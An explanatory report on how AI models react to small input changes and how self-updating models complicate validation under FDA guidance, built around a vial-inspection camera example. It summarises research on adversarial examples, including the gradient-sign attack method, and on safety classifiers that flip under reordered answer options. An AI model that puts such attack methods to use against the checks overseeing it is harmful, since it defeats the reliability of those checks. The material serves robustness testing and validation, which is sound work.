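# Input sensitivity and self-modification in AI models, and how regulated systems that use them are validated

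## What changes in a learned model, and what validation assumes

A learned model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers, its parameters, come from fitting data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Drug makers, device makers, aviation firms and banks use such models or want to, and their regulators expect evidence that a model works, both before anyone relies on it and afterwards. Two properties complicate that evidence. A small change in a model's input may sharply change its output. Some models also alter themselves in use, so today's inputs affect tomorrow's outputs.

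*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for makers of drugs and biological products, warns that AI models "may be highly sensitive to variations or changes in model inputs", for example because they are "data-driven and can be self-evolving", meaning that they can adapt without any human intervention. It therefore recommends that companies keep monitoring a model's performance for as long as they use it.

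### Two properties in one sentence

A model can be written as y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y is the output and θ (theta) is all the parameters. Input sensitivity is how much y changes when x changes by a given amount. The ratio |f(x + δ; θ) − f(x; θ)| / |δ| measures it for a small change δ in x, with θ held fixed. This ratio can be very large at some inputs even if the model's parameters never change.

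It is reasonable to expect a data-driven model to be brittle, because training constrains its outputs near the examples in the data and much less elsewhere. The law firm Crowell & Moring takes this view in *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), an alert to drug developers. The alert attributes "brittleness" to the way learned parameters interact with an input at the margin, and its explanation does not involve self-modification.

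In self-evolution, the system applies an update rule U to its own parameters θ after each input x, so that θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), x(t)). It uses the new parameters to produce the next output, which therefore depends on all earlier inputs as well as the current one.

A manufacturing example from the FDA's draft illustrates the difference. A company fills vials with an injectable drug and uses a camera system with a model that estimates from images whether each vial holds the right volume. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct fill is 10.0 mL, and that the system rejects any vial more than 0.3 mL below a reference value. Suppose also that the system moves this reference one hundredth of the way towards each new measurement, to keep up with slow changes in lighting or glass. A single vial that is 0.5 mL short shifts the reference by only 0.005 mL. But if the filling pump wears so that each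 vial receives 0.001 mL less than the one before, the reference stays within 0.1 mL of the falling fill volume. The system rejects none of these vials, and after a thousand it is passing vials that hold 9 mL. With a reference fixed at 10.0 mL, it would have started rejecting them after about 300.

A system that barely reacts to any single input can still go badly wrong by changing itself, and a model that never changes can be extremely sensitive to its inputs. The FDA's wording is defensible if "changes in model inputs" includes slow changes in a long stream of inputs, because a self-evolving model does respond to those. But sensitivity and self-modification call for different precautions. A company can test for sharp reactions before release, and the results hold as long as the model stays the same. If the model then modifies itself, they describe a function that the company no longer runs.

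Elsewhere in the passage the FDA does draw such a distinction. It tells companies to anticipate "inherent, model-directed changes" and to evaluate them alongside the intentional changes that people make. It also describes data drift, in which a model performs worse because its inputs differ from its training data. This can happen even if the model is neither sensitive nor changing. The broader term is distribution shift, a difference between the population of inputs or outcomes a model was trained on and the population in use. Drift, in the narrower sense, is distribution shift that develops over time while the model is in use.

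### Locked, versioned adaptive and self-evolving models

A locked model is one whose parameters do not change in use. The vial camera is locked if its maker trains it once, installs it and does not change its parameters afterward. The law firm Fenwick writes in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* that the traditional way of regulating medical software assumes that algorithms are locked.

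A versioned adaptive model changes in distinct steps, each producing a fixed version that someone can test. The vial camera is versioned adaptive if engineers retrain it every six months on recent images, test the result and install it as a new version. Between installations it behaves exactly like a locked model. A self-evolving model, or a system built around one, changes its own parameters, memory or instructions while in use, without human involvement. The camera with the moving reference is a very simple example of a self-evolving system.

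The last two categories, versioned adaptive and self-evolving models, differ in whether a person approves each change, regardless of its size. A completely retrained model is versioned adaptive if it is tested and signed off, while a model that makes a tiny automatic correction after every vial is self-evolving.

The change can also occur outside the model's parameters. In August 2026 the FDA's centre for medical devices published a discussion paper on generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the centre counts changes to prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails among the ways such devices evolve. A language model with frozen parameters can therefore be part of a self-evolving system, such as one that writes notes to itself and reads them the next day.

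A locked model is not necessarily deterministic. It can give different outputs for identical inputs if its program draws random numbers when it runs. Its accuracy can also fall if the vials change, even though the model has not.

The FDA's vocabulary is unsettled on these points. The agency says it typically assesses AI on "locked data and information" from one point in time, so "locked" describes the data, not the model. PhRMA, the US drug industry's lobby group, asked the agency to define "locked data", "validation" and even "model", as Al-Faruque reported in *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA’s AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (2025). BIO, which represents biotechnology companies, welcomed the agency's openness to models that self-evolve. BIO's reading seems right, because nothing in the draft guidance forbids such models, though companies are to identify and evaluate the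 changes the models make.

### What validation consists of, and what it takes for granted

In a regulated industry, validation is documented evidence that a system does what its intended use requires. Machine-learning engineers often use the same word for tuning a model on held-out data, but the FDA expressly avoids that usage. In the draft, the agency mostly uses the term "credibility", meaning trust in a model's performance for a particular purpose, established by collecting evidence.

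The procedure has seven steps, and their order matters. A company states the question that the model will help to answer, defines the model's role, assesses the risk, and writes a plan for showing that the model is good enough. It then carries out the plan, documents the results and any deviations from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate. The plan should include the acceptance criteria, the performance figures the model must reach, because a company that chose them after seeing the results could always find some that its model met. The FDA wants stricter criteria where the risk is higher.

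The test data must be independent of the developers' training and tuning data. For the vial camera, the test data could be images from production batches that the developers did not use. A reference method such as weighing would establish the true volume of each vial. The FDA asks companies to describe how well the reference method performs and to give a confidence interval with every performance estimate. If a person works with the model's output, the company should test the person and the model together.

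Once the system is running, the company uses change control, within its quality system, to evaluate each proposed change to the model and each change in the factory that might affect the model. It then decides how much of the testing to repeat.

Suppose the manufacturer runs 3,000 underfilled vials past the camera and the camera flags every one. By a standard statistical rule, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so the camera misses fewer than about one underfilled vial in a thousand. This result holds for one set of parameters θ and one population of vials P. The patient depends on the miss rate next spring, when both the parameters and the vials may be different. To apply the result then, the manufacturer has to assume that the function stays fixed and that future inputs resemble the tested ones.

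Self-evolution breaks the assumption that the function stays fixed. Input sensitivity leaves that assumption intact but makes it harder to meet the other one, that inputs in use resemble those tested, because a more sensitive model needs a closer resemblance. If a new supplier's glass reflects slightly more light, a camera with low sensitivity will give nearly the same volumes as before, and the old test remains a good guide. A highly sensitive camera may misread a large share of the new vials, even though the images look the same to a person. With a self-evolving camera, the new glass distorts the readings, and the distorted readings then feed into the update.

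The FDA's device centre has begun to doubt that the usual kind of testing is workable for generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the centre's August 2026 paper explores moving away from evaluation methods designed for software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs, since nobody can test every input a generative AI device might receive. The centre is considering an approach closer to how hospitals credential doctors, with benchmark tests of knowledge and safety behaviour followed by confirmation under real or clinically representative conditions. The paper does not commit the agency to any of this. A vial camera is easier to validate because it takes in one type of image and returns one judgement.

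### Context of use and risk: the vial camera

The evidence a company needs depends on what it uses the model for. The FDA calls this the context of use, meaning the model's specific role and scope in answering a stated question. In the vial example, the question is whether multidose vials of an injectable drug, "Drug B", meet the specifications for fill volume. The model's role is to analyse images of every vial and determine whether the volume deviates. Its scope is limited because the manufacturer also measures the volume independently in a representative sample from each batch before releasing it, so the model is not the only basis for release. Without that sampling, the same software would have a different context of use and would need different evidence.

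The FDA defines model risk as the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. The company rates its two components separately. Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence relative to the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is the significance of the harm a wrong answer could cause, based on how severe and how probable that harm is. The FDA arranges the two in a matrix in which risk rises as either increases.

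For Drug B, the consequence is high because volume is a critical quality attribute, a property that must stay within limits for the product to be acceptable. A nurse who cannot draw the labelled amount from a vial, or who pools several vials to make up one dose, may give the wrong dose. Model influence would also be high if the decision relied on the camera alone, but the batch samples provide separate evidence on the same question, so the FDA rates the influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

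Sampling cannot reduce the decision consequence, because the agency defines it by the question alone, regardless of how a model is used to answer it. A camera on the line does not make an underfilled vial any less dangerous. The draft's other example is a clinical trial in which participants take "Drug A", which can cause a life-threatening reaction. A model alone, with no second source of evidence, determines which participants can go home afterwards and which must stay in hospital for 24 hours. The risk is high because influence and consequence are both high.

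The protection the samples give depends on how the camera fails. If its reference has drifted down to 9 mL along with a worn pump, nearly every vial in the batch is short and even a small sample will expose the fault. But if only one vial in a thousand is underfilled and the manufacturer measures 20 vials per batch, the chance that the sample contains a bad vial is about 2 per cent. For such occasional faults the camera is almost the only check, and "low influence" seems to understate its role. The FDA says that rating the risk takes expert judgement and encourages companies to discuss it with the agency early.

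The FDA may ask for very little information about some models rated low-risk, but for those rated high-risk it may want a full description of the model, its data, its training and its testing. A company whose evidence falls short can do more testing, add development data, introduce further controls, or change the modelling approach. It can also lower the model's influence by bringing in other evidence, as the batch sampling does for Drug B. If none of these is enough, it has to revise or abandon the proposed use.

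### Status of the guidance

Official listings show no final version of the FDA document. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, lists it as a draft issued on 7 January 2025, and the FDA's own page labels it "Not for implementation". Even a final version would not be binding, because "should" in an FDA guidance marks a recommendation and companies may take another approach that satisfies the law. The underlying manufacturing regulations are already binding, and they make a company's quality control unit responsible for the finished drug whether or not a camera inspected it.

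According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the agency's draft drew on more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, and on over 800 comments on an earlier discussion paper. Al-Faruque counted more than 100 further comments after the draft was published. In one, the Critical Path Institute, a research non-profit, asked for discussion of model stability and sensitivity during development.

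It is hard to say when the agency will finish. Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reported that Commissioner Marty Makary, a strong promoter of AI, had stepped down and that the chief AI officer had left. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that AI remained a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, whom the FDA had named as a contact for the draft, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now led and governed the agency-wide work.

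The *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), which lists the drafts that the FDA's drug centre plans to issue this year, includes a separate one on AI and quality in pharmaceutical manufacturing that would apply more directly to a vial camera. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency also issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Updates For The Life Sciences Industry Q1 2026* lists clear context of use, risk-based performance assessment and life cycle management among them, so these ideas no longer depend on whether the draft is finalised. Under an executive order, the FDA (2026) now writes "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "Artificial Intelligence", which matters when searching for its newest material.

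## Why a small change in one input can change the output

Suppose the vial camera's model computes a single score from each image, and the system rejects the vial if the score is above zero. An image of 10,000 pixels is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, one for the brightness of each pixel. The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary, which separates images of passed vials from images of rejected ones. An image's margin is its distance from that boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that could reverse the decision.

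Any system that turns a continuous quantity into a yes or no has a boundary where a tiny change in the input reverses the output. If the minimum fill is 9.7 mL, a perfect inspector passes a vial of 9.701 mL and rejects one of 9.699 mL, so a reversal after a tiny change does not prove a fault. The boundary becomes a problem when it lies close to images of vials that are clearly full or clearly underfilled, because a small change in the image can then cause a wrong decision.

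### Gradient, Lipschitz constant and a worked example

The gradient of the score at a particular image is a list of 10,000 numbers, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the score rises as that pixel brightens. Changing the image in the direction of the gradient raises the score fastest, while a small change at right angles to it has almost no effect.

The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖ holds for every image x and every change δ, where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. It limits how much the output can change per unit of input change. If an image scores 2 and L is 4, no change smaller than 0.5 can bring the score to zero, so the margin is at least 0.5. Engineers can sometimes prove such limits before release.

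In a simple linear model, small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the output. One such model scores a 10,000-pixel image by multiplying each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the products. Brightening every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkening every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01 raises the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per pixel, or 1.0 in total. A person would be unlikely to notice the change, because an ordinary digital image stores brightness in steps of 1/255 and each pixel moves by less than three steps.

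If a coin toss decides whether each pixel brightens or darkens, most of the contributions cancel. The score then typically moves by 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth of the worst case. Even in a million random trials, the largest movement would usually be about 0.05. An engineer who tested this model with random noise would find it very stable and would never come near the worst case.

The random change and the worst-case change are the same size. Measured by straight-line distance in the 10,000-dimensional space, both have size 1, and L is 1. Measured by the largest change to any single pixel, both have size 0.01, and L is 100. A value of L is therefore meaningless unless the measure of size is stated with it.

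A change in lighting can affect the score much more than random noise does, even when nobody intends harm, if it lines up partly with the weights. A brighter lamp might add 0.01 to every pixel. With 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative weights, the effects cancel exactly, but with 6,000 positive and 4,000 negative weights, the score rises by 0.2, which is 20 times the typical result of random noise.

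### The first adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network give a chosen wrong label. They succeeded for every image they tried, in every network they studied, usually with changes that people could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

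One network that read handwritten digits misread 1.54 per cent of its test images. Changes averaging 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3 per cent of images.

To test whether these weak spots were peculiar to one network, the team trained networks on separate halves of the data. They built adversarial examples against a network trained on one half and enlarged the changes to size 0.1. These examples fooled a network trained on the other half 43 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent for random noise of the same size. At least some of the weakness must therefore come from the task or the training method.

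The team also calculated an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time. The eight bounds they list range from 2.75 to 11, and their product, nearly 800,000, is an upper bound for the whole network. The team pointed out that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist, since the true constant may be far lower.

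*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that small input changes can change the output because deep networks are too linear. Many people had at first blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. If a linear model takes n pixels as input and its weights have average size m, moving every pixel by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by εmn. That shift grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. The paper uses this argument to derive an attack that needs little computation. It computes the gradient once, then moves each pixel by ε according to the sign of the gradient at that pixel.

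A purely linear model classified images as 3s or 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent, which this method raised to 99 per cent. The changes, made with ε set to 0.25, were clearly visible, but people could still read the digits. A more complex network misclassified 89.4 per cent of such images. Training it on adversarial examples reduced that to 17.9 per cent, while training it with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate between 86 and 90 per cent, because random noise rarely changes an image in the direction that causes errors.

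### Why training produces such functions

High dimension makes large responses possible, but it does not explain why training produces weights that respond this way. One reason is that training reinforces any pattern that helps predict the answer, however fragile.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, demonstrated this with small medical images. They altered each training image very slightly until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. To a specialist, the images would look unchanged but wrongly labelled. A new network trained only on these data still reached 59 per cent accuracy, averaged over the classes, on the original tissue images with their correct labels, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. The fragile patterns therefore carry real information, and a network trained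 only for accuracy benefits from using them.

Other features, which researchers call shortcuts, predict the answer in the training data but are incidental to the task. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The vial camera could learn a shortcut if its developers photographed all their underfilled vials on one afternoon when the lamp was slightly dim. Darkness would then predict underfilling, and the model would do well in any test on images from the same session.

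Shortcuts remain common in recent models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that large models for tissue images learn features specific to the hospital an image came from. In industrial inspection, *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports that replacing only the background behind each product lowered the performance of popular defect detectors by 1.7 to 16 percentage points.

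D'Amour and colleagues showed that two models from the same training procedure often have different defects, which shortcuts alone would not explain. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training population. These models may behave very differently on data from outside that population, and their accuracy on the held-out data gives no reason to prefer one of them.

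Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

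The team repeated the exercise with ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, testing them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two copies gave nearly identical probabilities for the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new one. The new-camera set had only 287 images, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance would not easily explain the difference. If the vial manufacturer's engineers rerun the same training on the same data with a new seed, nobody will have measured how the resulting model responds to a new lamp.

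### Lighting, scanners and other natural changes

Models have improved greatly since those experiments, but in measurements from 2025 and 2026 they still react strongly to ordinary changes in how a device captures an image. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, January 2026) reports a test of 14 models on images of the same 384 slides of breast tumour tissue, each scanned on five scanners. Because the tissue was identical, any difference in the results came from the scanning.

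Changing the scanner shifted the models' probabilities, so some patients' classifications changed when the threshold stayed fixed. Agreement between scanners, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85 depending on the model and the task. The models still looked robust by a common measure, AUC (also written AUROC), which stayed largely the same across scanners. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 50 per cent amounts to guessing. A vial camera could fail in the same way. If a new lamp lowered every reading by 0.2 mL, the camera would still rank the vials perfectly but would reject many good ones.

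Being larger or newer did not protect a model from the effects of small input changes. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) reports weaknesses in all 20 models it covers. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), the larger of two networks was more accurate on clean tissue images but not consistently more robust on images degraded by blur and similar faults.

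The closest evidence to the vial line comes from factory inspection. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) tested detectors that look for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They left some images unchanged, darkened others by 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and shrank the rest by 5, 10 or 15 per cent. None of these changes affects whether a product is correct. Efe and Temizel also distinguished two ways a detector's performance can drop. It may become worse at telling good products from bad ones even when all the images are equally dark. Or it may still rank products well at each brightness, but its scores shift as the brightness changes, so no single threshold works for a mix of light and dark images.

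| Detector | AUROC, unaltered images (%) | AUROC, mixed conditions (%) | Points lost within a condition | Points lost between conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 68.1 | 22.7 | 6.9 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 62.3 | 10.8 | 23.3 |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | 93.2 | 92.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| AnomalyCLIP | 57.3 | 54.3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

CSAD and SALAD, the best detectors on unaltered images, lost the most performance when the images were changed. Both score a product at least partly by how much its image differs from images of good products, so a darker image of a perfect product can be scored as defective. Setting a separate threshold for each lighting condition would recover most of SALAD's loss. Most of CSAD's loss would remain, so a factory using it would have to keep the lighting and camera position as they were in training. Efe and Temizel's own classifier held up even though this version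 was trained without darkened or shrunken images. However, they made all these changes in software, and a failing lamp would also cause uneven light and sensor noise.

The effects of real lighting changes are less clear-cut. In *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 8,000 inspection images, including some of transparent objects, under several lighting conditions. One test set shows the same scenes under regular and varied lighting. According to *SuperAD* (2025), one detector's score for locating defects dropped by 51.1 per cent when the lighting varied.

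The images include vials, whose liquid refracts light. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compares two versions of another detector under each condition. Underexposure made both versions worse, while overexposure changed little. One lighting change, applied only to the vials, made both versions better at telling defective images from good ones, by 6.7 and 12.0 points, but worse at locating the defect, by 8.9 and 13.2 points. These results suggest that a manufacturer should measure the output it will use, though they come from a single training run and one type of object, so they may not hold elsewhere.

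### Whether the worst case matters when nobody is attacking

Researchers disagree about whether the maker of a vial camera should care about worst-case pixel patterns, since nobody is trying to fool the camera. Kindermans and Staats (2022) give a reason to doubt it in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. They built a visual task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors clustered near that boundary, on images that people also find difficult, while adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere. When the researchers allowed only changes that kept the image realistic for the task, 90 per cent of the adversarial errors disappeared. This suggests that most worst-case patterns are images that no camera would take.

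Defences against such patterns also transfer poorly. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that methods that worked against synthetic changes gave little or no consistent improvement on real ones. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) traces one conflict between adversarial and natural robustness to how adversarial training affects a model's reliance on shortcuts. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) proposes training against models of natural variation, such as changes in lighting or weather. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) calls the security case for the standard small-change setting weak and suggests presenting the work as basic machine learning research.

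One reason to study the worst case is that, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains, performance under the worst change in a set is a lower bound on performance under every change in that set. If no pattern that changes each pixel by up to 0.01 can reverse a decision, then no lamp flicker of that size can either. But the bound covers only the chosen set. A lamp that dims by 20 per cent is far outside a limit of 0.01 per pixel, and for most natural changes nobody has a good mathematical description of what the set should contain.

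Worst-case errors may also be less unusual than they look. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) links them to ordinary mistakes on noisy images, and the linear model shows how. If an image's score is only 0.02 from the boundary, random changes of 0.01 per pixel will push it across about 2 per cent of the time, while a worst-case change needs just 0.0002 per pixel. Both errors result from the same small margin, so even occasional mistakes in random noise are a sign that much smaller changes can also cause errors.

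Mouton and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that worst-case training can help even when no one is attacking the model. It raised accuracy from 25 to 46 per cent on tissue images with added noise, blur, altered contrast and similar faults, and from 28 to 61 per cent on retinal scans with such faults. Accuracy on clean images fell from 89 to 76 per cent for tissue and from 83 to 73 per cent for retinal scans. The faults were artificial and the images were tiny. The team also did not test whether training directly on such faults would have worked as well or better.

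For the vial camera, losing ten points on normal images would not be worthwhile, because the manufacturer can control the lamp. Searching all possible pixel patterns is also a poor way to predict how many underfilled vials the camera will miss next month. It is more useful to search for the worst case among the lighting levels, camera positions and types of glass that can occur on the line, because random sampling may miss a bad combination.

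Which input changes a model should be tested against depends on what the FDA calls its context of use, and may differ where someone has a motive to interfere. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on robustness standards under the EU AI Act, compares two studies of medical image classifiers. One used six kinds of attack at three strengths each, while the other tested the model on a dataset with a different distribution. The paper describes manipulation as a plausible risk in digital pathology and says that such systems need testing against attacks.

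### Wanted and unwanted sensitivity

The manufacturer wants the camera's reading to respond strongly to the level of liquid in the vial and weakly to everything else. A camera that gave the same reading for every vial would be stable but useless. The size of a change in the image does not reliably show whether the liquid level has changed or something else has.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an underfill of 0.3 mL lowers the liquid line by two rows of pixels across a width of 50, and changes each of those 100 pixels by 0.3. Measured as a straight-line distance, the change is 0.3 × √100 = 3. A fading lamp that darkens all 10,000 pixels by 0.06 is harmless, but it produces a change of 0.06 × √10,000 = 6, twice as large as the change from the dangerous underfill.

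If the manufacturer relied only on a low Lipschitz constant to suppress the lamp's effect, L would have to be at most 0.05 mL per unit to guarantee that the reading moved by no more than 0.3 mL. An underfill of 0.3 mL could then move the reading by at most 0.15 mL, so the camera would pass the short vial. A low Lipschitz constant limits the model's sensitivity to every change in the image, but the model has to be insensitive to the lamp while remaining sensitive to the fill level.

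Thiringer and colleagues found that a model can be stable across scanners without being useful. Of the 14 models they tested, an old network trained on everyday photographs gave the most similar internal representations of the same slide across scanners, because it represented all slides as nearly alike. It was also among the worst at predicting tumour characteristics. In Efe and Temizel's test, AnomalyCLIP lost only three points under changed conditions, but it had performed barely better than chance before the change.

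Developers can train a model to ignore irrelevant changes if they know what those changes are. Efe and Temizel trained their classifier on images of good products and on edited copies in which a part was missing or wrong. Lighting and camera position were largely the same in each pair, so the classifier could not use them to tell good from bad. They suspect that this is one reason the classifier was stable, though they did not isolate the cause. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a related method for pathology that trains a model on matching pieces of tissue from several scanners and stains. As the title states, the method improved both robustness and performance, so the trade-off that Mouton and colleagues found is not inevitable.

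For the vial camera, developers could photograph the same full and underfilled vials under every lamp setting the line allows. The acceptance criteria would then need to set a minimum response to a real shortfall and a maximum response to changes in lighting, position and glass. The changes that fall under each limit depend on what the camera inspects. A camera that looks for cracks must react to small reflections that a fill-volume camera should ignore.

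## Why language models can answer the same question differently

Suppose the vial manufacturer also uses a language model to label each operator's note about the filling line "investigate" or "close". Two operators who describe the same leaking nozzle in different words may get different labels, and so may one operator who submits the same note twice. The cause may be the wording, random sampling, rounding in the computer's arithmetic, or a change the model's supplier has made.

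The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for an advisory committee, says that makers may intend such devices to give different outputs for the same input, and that slightly rephrasing a request can change the response.

### Wording and format

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how prompt formatting alone affects accuracy. They kept the instructions, examples and questions the same and changed only details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. For each of 53 tasks, they compared the best and worst accuracy among ten formats. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and with the model LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 points. A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another,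 so changing the format sometimes changed which model scored higher.

Newer models are still sensitive to wording. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on reworded questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, while rearranging the grammar lowered it by 1.64. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 80.0 to 70.7 per cent with synonyms. These figures probably overstate the models' sensitivity, because some of the synonyms changed the question. For example, the psychologist Abraham Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" became a "ladder of necessities", which is not the name of any theory. On a test of clinical guidelines, synonyms lowered the models' scores by only 1.25 points out of 50.

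The order of the options can matter more than the wording. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports tests in which small models decided whether to flag text as harmful. On one benchmark, OLMo-2-7B raised false alarms on 3 per cent of harmless texts and missed 80 per cent of harmful ones. When the testers swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", it raised false alarms on 73 per cent and missed 2 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B was steadier, and missed more than it falsely flagged under both orders. If the manufacturer's model behaved like OLMo-2-7B, an apparently harmless edit to the answer form could switch the system from closing most serious notes to investigating most trivial ones.

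Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. A common automatic method compares the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options, without checking the answer the model would write. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across 12 phrasings of the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a second language model compared Gemma-2's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Sclar and colleagues mostly used the probability method, so some of the spread they found may also come from the scoring.

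A model's average accuracy can stay stable across phrasings even when its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions, each asked in all 12 phrasings. The model was right every time or wrong every time on only 73 per cent of the questions, and on 52 per cent of the hardest science questions. These changes matter to an operator with a leaking nozzle, who depends on the answer to one note, though a developer comparing models may care only about the average.

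When a language model is the judge, its own sensitivity to input can also affect the results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models chose the better of two responses 20 times under each of two equivalent sets of instructions. The majority verdict was the same under both sets for eight of ten questions with one judge and seven of ten with the other. Ten questions is a small sample, and choosing between two responses is harder than checking an answer against a known correct one. In Hua and colleagues' study, the judge's verdicts closely matched the human checkers' verdicts.

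*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions. The study tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer-service and general assistance tasks, with five paraphrases of each instruction. Sensitivity to paraphrase varied widely between models, and the newest ones generally improved only modestly. Most agents coped better with simulated technical failures, such as a tool returning an error, than with paraphrases. The study measured sensitivity by dividing accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording. This ratio may understate the problem, because a task that newly fails and another that newly succeeds cancel out.

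### Temperature and sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token i in its vocabulary a score z(i), and the program around it turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over all tokens j, and T is a setting called the temperature. The program then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities.

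Suppose that after reading a note the model gives "investigate" a score of 2 and "close" a score of 1, and that every other token has a negligible chance. The odds of "investigate" are exp(1/T) to 1, where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1 the odds are about 2.7 to 1, so the system answers "investigate" 73 per cent of the time and "close" 27 per cent. The share of "investigate" is 62 per cent at a temperature of 2 and 88 per cent at 0.5. At 0.1 the system answers "close" about once in 22,000 runs. At a temperature of 0 the formula would require dividing by zero, so the program takes the token with the highest score instead.

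Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so sampling one different token can change the rest of the answer. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how such a difference can lead an agent to take a different action. Given the same complaint, a customer-service agent might look up an account on one run and pass the complaint to a person on another.

The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. According to Hydari and Iqbal, a run with a fixed seed is reproducible if the model, input, sampling method and numerical conditions are also the same. Runs with the same seed can still differ if a database changes between them or an agent rewrites its own instructions. The FDA's 2024 paper lists temperature among the design details that a device maker may need to supply,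 partly to show that the variability in performance is acceptable.

### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the sum of several numbers can depend on the order in which they are added. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up many numbers to score the possible next tokens, and if the two highest scores are almost equal, a rounding difference can change which token ranks first.

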